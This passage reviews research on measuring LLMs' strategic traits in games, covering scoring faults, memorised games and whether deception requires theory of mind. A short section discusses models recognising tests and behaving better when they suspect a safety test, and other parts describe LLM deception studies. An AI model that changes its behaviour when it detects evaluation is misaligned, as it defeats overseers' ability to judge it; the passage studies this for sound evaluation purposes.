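In another experiment, models from four families played the same deals against the same opponents with low and high thinking budgets. With the high budget, results improved by 0.06 chips per game for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.19 for GPT-5.4, 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant, and it came from three games. Extra thinking could improve planning, arithmetic or reading of the rules. The gains could be attributed to planning only if they were larger in games that require more of it.

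The researchers also had an LLM judge rate the reasoning behind 9,778 moves from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: reasoning about private information, planning depth and reasoning about the opponent. An extra point for reasoning about private information was worth 1.15 more chips in the third of games with the highest demand for it than in the other games. An extra point for planning depth was worth 0.93 more chips in the third of games with the highest temporal contingency than in the others. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such benefit.

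The same pattern appeared with four judges from three developers on a smaller sample, so it doesn't depend on one judge. The pattern is still only a correlation, and a model may write more about its hand when the hand is likely to decide the result. The correlations were not significant with an earlier set of axes, so they depend partly on how the demands are defined.

### Using knowledge of an opponent and acquiring it

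To exploit an opponent, a player must first find out how they play and then work out the best reply. Shadarevian and colleagues tested the second step by having three LLMs write complete strategies as programs for 20 games. Models played the same deals against these programs with and without the strategy in the prompt. Seeing the strategy improved their results by an average of 0.72 chips per game, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30.

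In five games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible replies to each program. The table shows the models' play on a scale from 0 (the worst reply) to 1 (the best).

| Player | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet replied almost perfectly once they knew the strategy, so they did worse in the hidden games because they didn't know it, not because they couldn't use it. Llama did no better when told the strategy, which suggests that it had trouble with the second step, although its scores are less certain. Models may also find it easier to use a strategy stated in the prompt than to use their own inferences. The models that Sobotka and colleagues tested often failed to use theirs.

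The hidden games don't measure how well a model learns about an opponent, because each match is a single deal. Measuring that would require a third condition, in which the strategy stays hidden but the model plays the same program many times and remembers the results. If Sonnet's score rose from 0.71 to 0.95, it would have closed 80% of the 0.30 gap. A model that stayed at 0.71 would be poor at learning about its opponent, though good at using such knowledge once it had it.

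### What a single deal can hide

In Kuhn poker, opponent modelling can be valuable and still have no effect on the score. Suppose half of all opponents fold every Queen to a bet and the other half never fold. A player who holds the Jack, the worst card, loses 1 chip by checking. Betting loses 0.5 chips on average against the first type and 2 against the second, or 1.25 if the player doesn't know which type it faces. In a single deal, even an excellent judge of opponents should therefore check, as should a player who ignores them.

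Over many deals, the better judge could notice which opponents fold, then bet against them and check against the others. Its average loss with a Jack would fall from 1 chip to 0.75. A tournament of single deals can't reward this skill, because the player sees how the opponent responds only when the deal is nearly over.

The opponent-dependence axis may also understate the value of knowing an opponent. Each simulated opponent has a separate random habit for every situation, so few are consistently timid or bold. Knowing which one a player faced was worth almost nothing in any of the 50 games. But knowing the strategies of the LLM-written programs was worth 0.72 chips, probably because those programs have more systematic habits.

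Astra's results in one three-card game illustrate the problem. A rule reveals who holds the Queen, and in equilibrium a player with the Jack bluffs 9 times in 13. Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama, which called with the Queen every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra led overall but finished 0.95 chips below average in this game. A player with memory could have stopped bluffing after a few calls, but Astra had no memory of earlier deals.

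## Faults that distort trait scores

A game that isolates one trait well can still give a false score if a fault occurs between the model's answer and the results table. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found several such faults when they checked the first version of their study against the raw transcripts, and they withdrew some of its main findings.

### Moves that no model chose

Seven models played 1,855 games of five kinds: Strategic Claim, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an auction in which players learn nothing about each other, Text-Dixit, and Say the Same Thing. In Text-Dixit, one player gives a clue to one of six scenes and predicts how confident the partner will be in their guess. In Say the Same Thing, two players try to name the same word.

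The researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini often used all of them on reasoning and returned no answer. The software then filled in a fixed move without reporting an error.

| Game | Move filled in | How the model then looked | Kimi K2's moves affected | GPT-5-mini's moves affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
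| Strategic Claim | Claim 1, challenge claims of 5 or more | Honest | 99.5% | 86% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Disloyal | 78% | 1% |
| Auction | Bid half of the item's value | Perfectly calibrated | 88.8% | 0% |

Kimi K2's missing answers were recorded as claims of 1, which can never be bluffs, so it seemed to bluff in only 0.3% of low-value rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its missing answers counted as defections against mostly cooperative opponents, and the first version of the paper credited it with "strategic defection timing". In the auction, missing answers were recorded as bids of half the item's value, which is the equilibrium bid, so a model that failed to answer looked as if it had calculated perfectly.

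Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were cut off rather than empty, and the software replaced 62.5% of its Text-Dixit moves with constants. In Say the Same Thing, 35.7% of all recorded moves were fragments of unfinished answers. As a result, "word" was the second most common word that players appeared to agree on.

The filled-in moves also distorted averages across models. In the last two rounds of Strategic Claim, the bluff rate was 0.515 among valid answers, but the recorded rate was 0.344. The recorded rate seemed to confirm the first version's prediction of 0.340, which was itself wrong because the researchers had derived it from payoffs the game didn't use. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma stayed at 89% or above among valid answers, but appeared to fall from 90% to 76% when the filled-in moves were included.

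Removing the invalid answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may run out of tokens on the decisions that are hardest for it. Suppose a model bluffs in half of its valid answers and 20% of its answers are missing. Its bluff rate over all rounds could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If 86% were missing, the range would be 7% to 93%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore left a model out of a game's ratings if fewer than half of its moves in that game were valid.

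### A correlation that four models cannot settle

The first version's main result was a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in Text-Dixit, used to measure reading others, and ratings in Strategic Claim, used to measure adversarial play. This suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. A real trade-off would have been strong evidence that the two are separate traits.

Much of the pattern came from the token limit. Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini had the lowest ratings in Strategic Claim because the software made most of their moves. But GPT-5-mini gave valid answers on about three quarters of its Text-Dixit turns and had the highest valid rating there, so it looked excellent at reading others and hopeless at adversarial play. Easy wins against the software's fixed moves also raised the other models' Strategic Claim ratings by 43 to 176 points.

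The rating method was also flawed, because it depended on the order of the matches and included matches between copies of the same model. Correcting the rating method alone changed the correlation to −0.81. When the researchers also removed invalid moves, only four models still had ratings in both games.

| Model | Text-Dixit, as recorded | Strategic Claim, as recorded | Text-Dixit, valid moves | Strategic Claim, valid moves |
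|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1399 | 1720 | 1398 | 1562 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1418 | 1656 | 1355 | 1507 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1466 | 1574 | 1415 | 1426 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1412 | 1693 | 1329 | 1517 |

Across these four models, the correlation is −0.98 with the recorded ratings and −0.36 with the valid ones. The models' own answers in these games were nearly all genuine, so the difference comes from moves the software made up for their opponents.

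The remaining correlation of −0.36 is almost uninformative, because with four models even a perfect correlation would not be statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from −0.96 to +0.85, which includes both a strong trade-off and a strong positive link. Leaving out Gemini 2.0 Flash would change the correlation to about +0.85. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the claim of a trade-off because the data can neither confirm nor refute it.

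The researchers withdrew their claim that the games captured more than general strategic competence. They had based it on near-zero correlations between the games and the auction, but could not reproduce those correlations from the transcripts. The recalculated correlations had magnitudes of around 0.3 to 0.4, based on six models and including Kimi K2's filled-in bids.

### The same game in other words

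Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether the description of Strategic Claim affects how often models bluff. Two models played against copies of themselves under three descriptions with the same payoffs, for ten games each. The table gives bluff rates for rounds in which the player's value was 3 or less.

| Description of the game | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a story about claims and challenges | 0.08 | 0.59 |
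| Formal, in academic language | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Minimal, with little more than the payoffs | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Claude Haiku looks far more willing to bluff than GPT-4o-mini with the original wording, but there is no clear difference between the models with the other two wordings. The standard errors are at most 0.05, so the jump in GPT-4o-mini's rate is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The test can't show which words caused the jump. Only the original prompt contained the word "bluff" and an example of bluffing. The other two displayed the legal claims as a range starting at the player's own value, which may have drawn attention to the higher claims available. Pechon-Elkins and Chun note that separating these possible causes would require prompts that vary each feature independently. They also call for a larger study in which different models play each other.

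The first version had reported no bluffing under the two new descriptions. The analysis program read each game's history from a field that the reworded prompts lacked, so it found no rounds to count and recorded a rate of zero instead of a missing value.

### Winning because others fail

Invalid moves also affected *MINDGAMES*, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. In it, 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 matches across four games, first on an open ladder and then in a final stage. On the ladder, some agents inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating weak agents that the organisers kept online. The organisers then examined how often matches in the final stage went wrong.

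| Game | Matches in the final stage | Matches with a recorded error | What happened after an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player Prisoner's Dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | The software entered "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | A second one in a row lost the match |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | An illegal clue lost the match |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | A second invalid vote in a row removed the player |

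In Secret Mafia, a game for six players, two of them secretly in the Mafia, an agent could rise in the ranking by sending valid moves while others dropped out. The top-ranked agent in the division for small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 matches, but its opponents made errors in 129. In 61 matches, an opponent forfeited. Matches that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12, which left little time to deceive or detect deception.

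A few unreliable agents may have caused much of this. The fifth-ranked agent made errors in 111 of its 132 matches. The division had only seven ranked agents for six seats, so one bad agent could affect most matches.

Opponents' errors explain the ranking of the top three agents less well. Each agent's opponents made errors in about 99% of its matches and forfeited in 43% to 48%, yet the three agents won 73%, 64% and 46% of their matches. Skill could explain these differences, but so could luck in the assignment of roles, since agents generally won more often as Mafia.

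The organisers consider Colonel Blotto much easier to interpret, and its top three small-model agents made no errors in 446 matches. But the fourth-ranked agent won about 73 of its 183 matches, and 71 of those wins came from opponents forfeiting. The fifth-ranked agent forfeited 77 of its 79 matches. Neither result shows much about how well the agent models its opponents.

In Codenames, a player gives one-word clues to help a teammate find secret words on a board, and may not use those words as clues. The top three agents broke this kind of rule in 6% to 25% of their matches, while opponents did so in 35% to 52%. The ranking therefore depends on both skill at giving and reading clues and the ability to follow the rules.

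The Prisoner's Dilemma has no recorded errors because the software replaced every invalid decision with cooperation. A model that failed to answer would look loyal in this version but disloyal in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's. The organisers acknowledge the replacement but still consider this game among the most interpretable. A count of the replaced decisions would make that judgement easier to check.

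The organisers suggest treating a ranking as a measure of reliability if more than about 30% of matches contain an error and failed matches typically end before reaching half their normal length. These thresholds come from the same four games, so they may not suit other games. For future tests, the organisers have released a fixed set of opponents that rarely make errors in most of the games, and a procedure for reporting each side's errors next to the rating.

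The competition also showed how much a score can depend on the software around a model. In one team's own tests of Secret Mafia, a social deduction game, GPT-5-mini won 15% of matches with a minimal prompt and 70% when one agent assessed the situation and another chose the action.

### Games that models already know

A model may also succeed because it has seen the answer before. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested the small model Qwen3.5-9B on textbook games and on unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs. It solved the textbook games but only 34% of the random games with two actions per player, 18% of those with three and 2% of those with five.

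For each random game, the model had to state how often each player should choose each action. The researchers scored the answer by its exploitability, which measures how much the players could gain by switching to their best replies:

$$\text{exploitability} = \frac{\max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^{\top}A)_j}{2(\max A - \min A)}.$$

Here *A* is the table of the first player's payoffs, and *p* and *q* are the proposed mixed strategies for the two players. A score below 0.10 counted as a solution, and the model got four attempts. In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, if the second player chooses heads half the time, the score is 0.05 when the first player chooses heads 60% of the time, which passes, and 0.25 when the first player always chooses heads, which fails.

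A simple rule, always choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, solved 72%, 74% and 28% of games across the three sizes. Qwen3.5-9B did much worse than this rule, which supports the view that it had remembered the textbook answers. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the random games also required exact proportions in a strict format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a usable answer only 8% of the time. After training on solved games with two or three actions, Qwen3.5-9B solved 61% of games with five actions, so its earlier low score did not reflect a fixed limit.

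Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, instead disguised a familiar game, tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged in a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to every number and raises the target to 30. The table shows how often models chose a best move against a perfect opponent, excluding positions where every move was equally good.

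| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Harder number disguise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Four of the six models played tic-tac-toe at least as well when it was disguised. They could still have recognised the game and recalled how to play it, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its reasoning summaries of the disguised game. This is evidence against simple recall, though a model may recognise a game without writing its name. Familiarity with a game also doesn't guarantee good play. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten Connect Four games against a program that searches ahead.

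The two studies don't contradict each other. A model that recognizes a disguised game can still use a memorized solution, but new payoffs change the solution, so the model has to work it out. Computer-generated games such as those of Shadarevian and colleagues change both the rules and the solution. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further checks: adding irrelevant text to a game and starting a second game in the same conversation. A drop in performance under either check would suggest that the model has trouble with distractions rather than with the game itself.

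### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a game may recall a strategy for it, and a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. Such recognition matters most when measuring propensities. Many strategic game prompts tell the model that it is playing a game, so a model that bluffs in them may still be honest with a real customer. A model that suspects a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would.

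A model may notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the absence of such mentions can't rule out that it recognised the test. Comparing paired scenarios with and without signs of a test is a better check, which the results of Kumarage and colleagues also support. One pair is not enough, because rewording Strategic Claim changed GPT-4o-mini's behaviour even though the payoffs stayed the same. If a model misleads buyers in 40% of ordinary sales conversations and in 10% of those with signs of a test, and the gap appears across many differently worded pairs, test recognition is a likely explanation.

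### What to check in a trait score

Before relying on a trait score, a reader should look for the following:

- The share of empty, unreadable and illegal answers for each model in each game, and what the software did with them. An average over all models can hide one that almost never answered.
- The token limit, and whether hidden reasoning counts towards it.
- The prompts, memory and tools that each model had, since a better harness can look like a better model.
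- Ratings recalculated from error-free matches, next to the ratings from all matches.
- Results for each role and type of opponent.
- The scores of a random player and of a simple fixed rule in the same game.
- Results under several descriptions of the game, and in versions with new payoffs as well as new names.
- The number of models behind any correlation, with an interval that takes account of how few there are.
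- Raw transcripts that other researchers can check. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could correct their results because they had kept theirs.

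## How far the traits overlap

Even without such faults, two scores can measure the same ability under different names. Some traits may also depend on others by definition, so it helps to work out what the definitions imply before looking at the data.

### Does deception need theory of mind?

Keller and Eisenmann trace one argument for a dependence to Wimmer and Perner's 1983 work on false beliefs. Its steps are:

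1. To deceive someone is to cause a false belief in them in order to reach a goal.
2. A player who does this must treat the other person's false belief as a step in its plan.
3. To plan for a false belief, the player must understand that others can believe false things.
4. That understanding is part of theory of mind, so deception requires theory of mind.

A Kuhn poker player can cause false beliefs and gain from them without having any notion of belief. Suppose a player only tracks the average that each action has earned with each card, and it has bet the Jack 20 times. It won 8 chips from the 8 times opponents folded and lost 24 from the 12 times they called. Its average loss is 0.8 chips per bet, compared with 1 chip for checking, so it keeps betting. Some opponents fold because they wrongly think it holds the King.

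Step 2 fails for this player. It keeps bluffing because false beliefs have benefited it, not because it plans to cause them. Whether this counts as deception depends on whether the definition requires intent. The definition in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does not require the sender to have any idea what the receiver thinks.

Shi and colleagues limit the claim to strategic deception, which they say requires representing others' beliefs, choosing actions for their expected consequences, and situational awareness, such as a model knowing whether it is in training or in use. In this form the claim is nearly true by definition, because a player can't try to create a false belief without representing that belief.

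*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima, 2025) proposes measuring theory of mind to help judge whether deceptive behaviour comes from covert, intentional processes. A high score would make intentional deception more plausible, but a low score wouldn't show that a model is safe, because models can also mislead people through learned habits.

Successful deception is weak evidence of theory of mind for the same reason. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by Hagendorff (2024) in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to the wrong room, while an older GPT-3 model failed to deceive even in simple scenarios. Better theory of mind could explain the difference, but Keller and Eisenmann note that memorisation, model size or training methods could too.

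### Needing, helping and being part of

"Deception depends on theory of mind" can mean three things, and each calls for different evidence.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception needs theory of mind | No model deceives well without it | One clear exception |
| Theory of mind helps deception | Improving it improves deception on average | No improvement when only theory of mind rises |
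| Theory of mind is part of deception | The two scores rise together by definition | Only an argument for another definition |

One trait can require another even if the two are only modestly correlated. Suppose a model needs good theory of mind to deceive well, and 10 of 20 models have it. If only five of those 10 deceive well, the correlation between the two traits is 0.58, because the other five have good theory of mind but don't deceive well.

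Planning helps with some kinds of deception but isn't needed for others. A player can give a false number in Strategic Claim, the game of claims and challenges, without thinking ahead. In the game Werewolf, a werewolf who has to answer questions over several days does better by preparing a story that will stay consistent. The survey *AI Deception* lists planning as a precondition for deception, along with perceiving the situation and carrying out the plan. That fits elaborate schemes, but the survey's definition of deception would also cover a model that bluffs out of habit, without planning.

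Players can cooperate without theory of mind. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move will cooperate throughout. Theory of mind helps more in Hanabi, where a hint is useful only if the partner understands it. But theory of mind can also help a player choose the best moment to betray a partner, so improving it doesn't necessarily increase cooperation.

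Some overlap comes from how researchers group the traits. Pechon-Elkins and Chun list bluffing under theory of mind, so a correlation between bluffing and theory of mind would partly reflect that grouping.

### Two traits, two tests each

A little algebra shows what to expect when a tester measures planning and theory of mind both at cards and in a written negotiation. Suppose a share *G* of the variation in each score comes from general ability, *T* from the trait, *M* from skill with the format, and the rest from noise. If these sources are independent and equally important in every test, the expected correlations are

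$$r_{\text{same trait, different format}} = G+T,$$
$$r_{\text{different trait, same format}} = G+M,$$
$$r_{\text{different trait, different format}} = G.$$

The table gives made-up correlations for three possible results.

| Pair of tests | Separate traits | One general ability | Skill at each format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning at cards and planning in negotiation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Planning at cards and theory of mind at cards | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
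| Planning at cards and theory of mind in negotiation | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

*T* is the top row minus the bottom row. It is 0.5 for separate traits and zero for one general ability. *T* is also zero in the last column, but there the two card tests agree because some models are good at cards.

A low correlation between planning and theory of mind scores isn't enough to show that the traits are separate, because noise in the tests also lowers the correlation. A precise estimate also requires many models. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the traits could be almost unrelated or strongly related.

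Pechon-Elkins and Chun measured each trait with only one game, so even with clean data, the correlation they withdrew could not have distinguished the effects of the traits from those of the games. Aoshima found that reading comprehension improved across a series of open-weight models without a comparable gain in theory of mind. This is weak evidence that theory of mind involves more than reading well, although the gap could also arise if the theory-of-mind test was harder.

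### One strength score or several?

Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein asked how many numbers per model they needed to predict success in games. In their Communicate-Predict-Act study, eight models played 928 matches in groups of two to five. Players exchanged messages in pairs and acted at the same time. There were five games:

- In Coalition, players agree on who joins a group and how to split the benefits.
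- In Scheduler, they have different favourites but must agree on one option, and failing to agree is worst for everyone.
- In Tragedy of the Commons, they draw on a shared resource that runs out if they take too much.
- In Survivor, they use limited ammunition to eliminate each other.
- In HUPI, they try to name the highest number that nobody else names.

Shoresh and colleagues rated the models by comparing players in the same match and by comparing players who had faced identical opponents in separate matches. The second comparison matters because one uncooperative player can lower everyone's score. The table gives Elo ratings for five of the eight models.

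| Model | Overall | Coalition | Scheduler | Commons | Survivor | HUPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1603 | 1680 | 1539 | 1686 | 1566 | 1647 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1551 | 1516 | 1645 | 1594 | 1479 | 1573 |
| Kimi K2 | 1514 | 1588 | 1556 | 1462 | 1536 | 1443 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1488 | 1479 | 1474 | 1469 | 1424 | 1581 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1420 | 1409 | 1459 | 1396 | 1396 | 1362 |

The researchers used the AUC (area under the curve) to judge how well these ratings predict results. The AUC is the chance that the predictor gave a player better odds in a randomly chosen comparison the player won than in one the player lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For example, if a predictor gives a player chances of 80%, 60% and 40% in three wins, and 50% and 30% in two losses, five of the six win-loss pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83.

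One overall rating per model gave an AUC of 0.67, and adjusting the ratings for each game raised it only to 0.69. When each model was given up to seven hidden strengths, which could matter more in some games than in others, the AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.70.

A single strength score therefore predicts about as well as several. But specialists would be hard to detect with only eight models and five games. Kimi K2 ranked second in Coalition, Scheduler and Survivor but seventh in the Commons. This could be a talent for making deals or just noise, and finding out which would take more games of each kind.

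The models also differed in how they played. The researchers compared the models' profiles on seven metrics, including influence, planning and theory of mind. Profiles of the same model in different games had an average correlation of 0.27, while those of different models in the same game averaged −0.05. Each model's profile, averaged over all games, was similar under two different background stories, with a mean correlation of 0.8.

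This is good evidence that models have persistent styles of play, but it doesn't show that the seven metrics measure seven separate traits. A model that writes long, careful reasoning might score high on both planning and learning, since an LLM judge rates both from that reasoning.

### Can behaviour in a match explain who won it?

Shoresh and colleagues next predicted results from what the players did in each match. For players *i* and *j*, their formula has the form

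$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)} = \sum_k g_k\,(m_{ik}-m_{jk}),$$

where *m<sub>ik</sub>* is player *i*'s score on metric *k* and *g<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that metric. The AUC was 0.75 with the same weights in every game and 0.82 with separate weights for each game. They tested the formula on models left out of the fitting, so it could not succeed just by learning which models were strong.

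Influence and transparency (being easy to predict) had the largest weights, followed by learning and assertiveness. Planning and theory of mind had the smallest weights. Being easily influenced was associated with losing. Assertiveness helped in some games and hurt in others, so using the same weights for every game understated its importance.

The rise from 0.67 to 0.82 is not a like-for-like improvement, because a rating is set before a match while these metrics are measured during it. The metrics predict the winner better, but they partly record how the match went.

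Winning may also increase a player's influence, because others want to join players who are winning. In Coalition, players who have agreed on a deal are easy to predict and share its benefits, so the deal could explain both their transparency and their success.

Two-player matches have a further problem. If A predicts 80% of B's actions and B predicts 60% of A's, A is 20 points ahead on theory of mind. But A's accuracy is also B's transparency score, so A is 20 points behind on transparency. These two metrics contribute

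$$0.2\,(g_{\text{theory of mind}} - g_{\text{transparency}})$$

to A's predicted advantage. Because transparency has the larger weight, predicting the opponent better counts against A. No two-player match on its own can show whether being readable helps or reading others hurts. Larger groups and comparisons across matches can separate them.

A trait with a small weight may still be necessary. If all eight models planned equally well, planning could not predict which won, even if every one needed it. Noisy scoring can also shrink a weight. When a second LLM judge scored the same material from 0 to 3, the two judges gave the same score 54% of the time and differed by two or more points 19% of the time. Noise can't fully explain the small weights, because the same judge also scored influence, which had one of the largest weights.

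A better test would use metrics from some matches to predict the results of other matches. Testers could also give one player accurate forecasts of the other players' moves. If that player did no better, poor prediction was not holding it back.

### Silent card games and talkative groups

Planning looked more important in the betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues. In the third of games where the best action depended least on later play and unseen cards, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips per game. It grew to 5.0 chips in the third where the best action depended on them most.

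In both studies, reading other players had little measurable benefit. Their findings on planning differ, possibly because the games differ. The card games are two-player, zero-sum and without messages, so a player can't win by making a deal. In the five group games, persuading others to accept a good deal can make a long plan unnecessary.

When Shoresh and colleagues removed communication, the differences between models became much smaller. This doesn't fit the explanation well, because if planning decides games without messages, the better planners should have kept a clear lead. But games such as HUPI may require little planning, so removing the messages would not make them a test of it.

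The studies also asked different questions about planning, so their answers could both be right even for the same set of games. Shoresh and colleagues asked whether a player who planned more than a rival got a better result, while Shadarevian and colleagues asked whether planning helped more in games that demanded more of it.

To find out what causes the difference, testers could run zero-sum and mixed-motive versions of the same game, each with and without messages. If talk is the cause, planning should matter less whenever players can send messages. If shared interests are the cause, planning should matter less in the mixed-motive versions, even without messages.

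Both studies found a large general component. In the card games, after the researchers corrected for noise, the variation from particular models doing well in particular games was about a third as large as the variation in overall strength. Without Llama 3.3 70B, which was far behind the rest, the ratio was about two-thirds, though the 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.31. One very weak model can therefore make strategic ability look more general than it is among the others.

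### Is depth of reasoning stable in people?

Traits measured in people can also fail to carry over from one game to another. In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015), 116 students played two families of games. In one undercutting game, both players pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking exactly one less, or by picking 4 when the other picks a higher number. A level-1 player picks 4, a level-2 player picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and in equilibrium both players pick 1.

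The other family consisted of guessing games in which each player had a different target. One player might aim for 1.4 times the other's guess, while the other aims for 0.9 times the first player's. The table shows how often a student had the same estimated level in two games, or in both families.

| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
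| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Undercutting family and guessing family | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level in one family didn't help predict their level in the other, or even which of two students would reason more deeply. Quizzes on general intelligence, memory and reading emotions from people's eyes mostly didn't predict levels either.

Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several rules of thumb and that different games trigger different ones. Measurement error may also hide some consistency across games. Only 14% of the guesses exactly matched the prediction for any level above 0, so the researchers had to estimate most players' levels in the guessing games from approximate matches.

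In *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, Cooper, Fatas and colleagues relied less on such estimates. They changed one player's payoffs at a time in closely related games. A level-1 player expects the rival to choose at random, so should respond only to changes in their own payoffs. In three of the five types of game, a level-2 player should respond only to changes in the rival's payoffs, because those change what a level-1 rival would do.

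Only about 20% of people clearly followed either pattern within a given type of game, and almost nobody kept the same level across those three types. A statistical model that allowed for mistakes classified 89% of people as switching between levels. People with higher scores on a reasoning test used higher levels more often but were no more consistent, so general ability may raise a person's average level without giving them a fixed one. The overall mix of levels was still stable enough to predict how a group would play a new type of game.

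### Why models may differ from people

Research on people has not produced an agreed list of separate social abilities to look for in models. In *The structure of social cognition*, Happé, Cook and Bird (2016) reviewed work on imitation, perceiving the movement of living things, empathy and theory of mind, and concluded that the field was far from agreeing on a list of processes or explaining how they group together. They also considered whether general processes such as attention and learning from rewards support several social abilities. In *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, Dowker and Frye (2025) wrote that researchers still debated whether theory of mind is a single ability.

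Even if researchers agreed on how these traits are related in people, the same structure might not apply to models. Keller and Eisenmann point out that language models receive different input from the world, learn through different objectives, and process information in regular layers instead of specialised brain regions. In people, for example, limited memory could restrict both planning and keeping track of beliefs. A model with the whole game in its prompt may not have that limit.

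Correlations also depend on which models a tester compares. If developers improve planning and theory of mind together in each new generation, the two scores will rise together even if training could improve either one alone. The correlation might then not hold for a model trained only on planning. Models from the same family share much of their training, so ten related models provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

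Researchers can test overlap more directly by retraining models than by correlating scores. They could train a model to plan in card games, then measure its planning and theory of mind in both card games and negotiation. If only planning improved, and did so in both settings, the two traits would be at least partly separable in that model. If all four scores rose, the training might have improved a shared ability. Researchers have already used training to separate resisting bad persuasion from accepting good persuasion.
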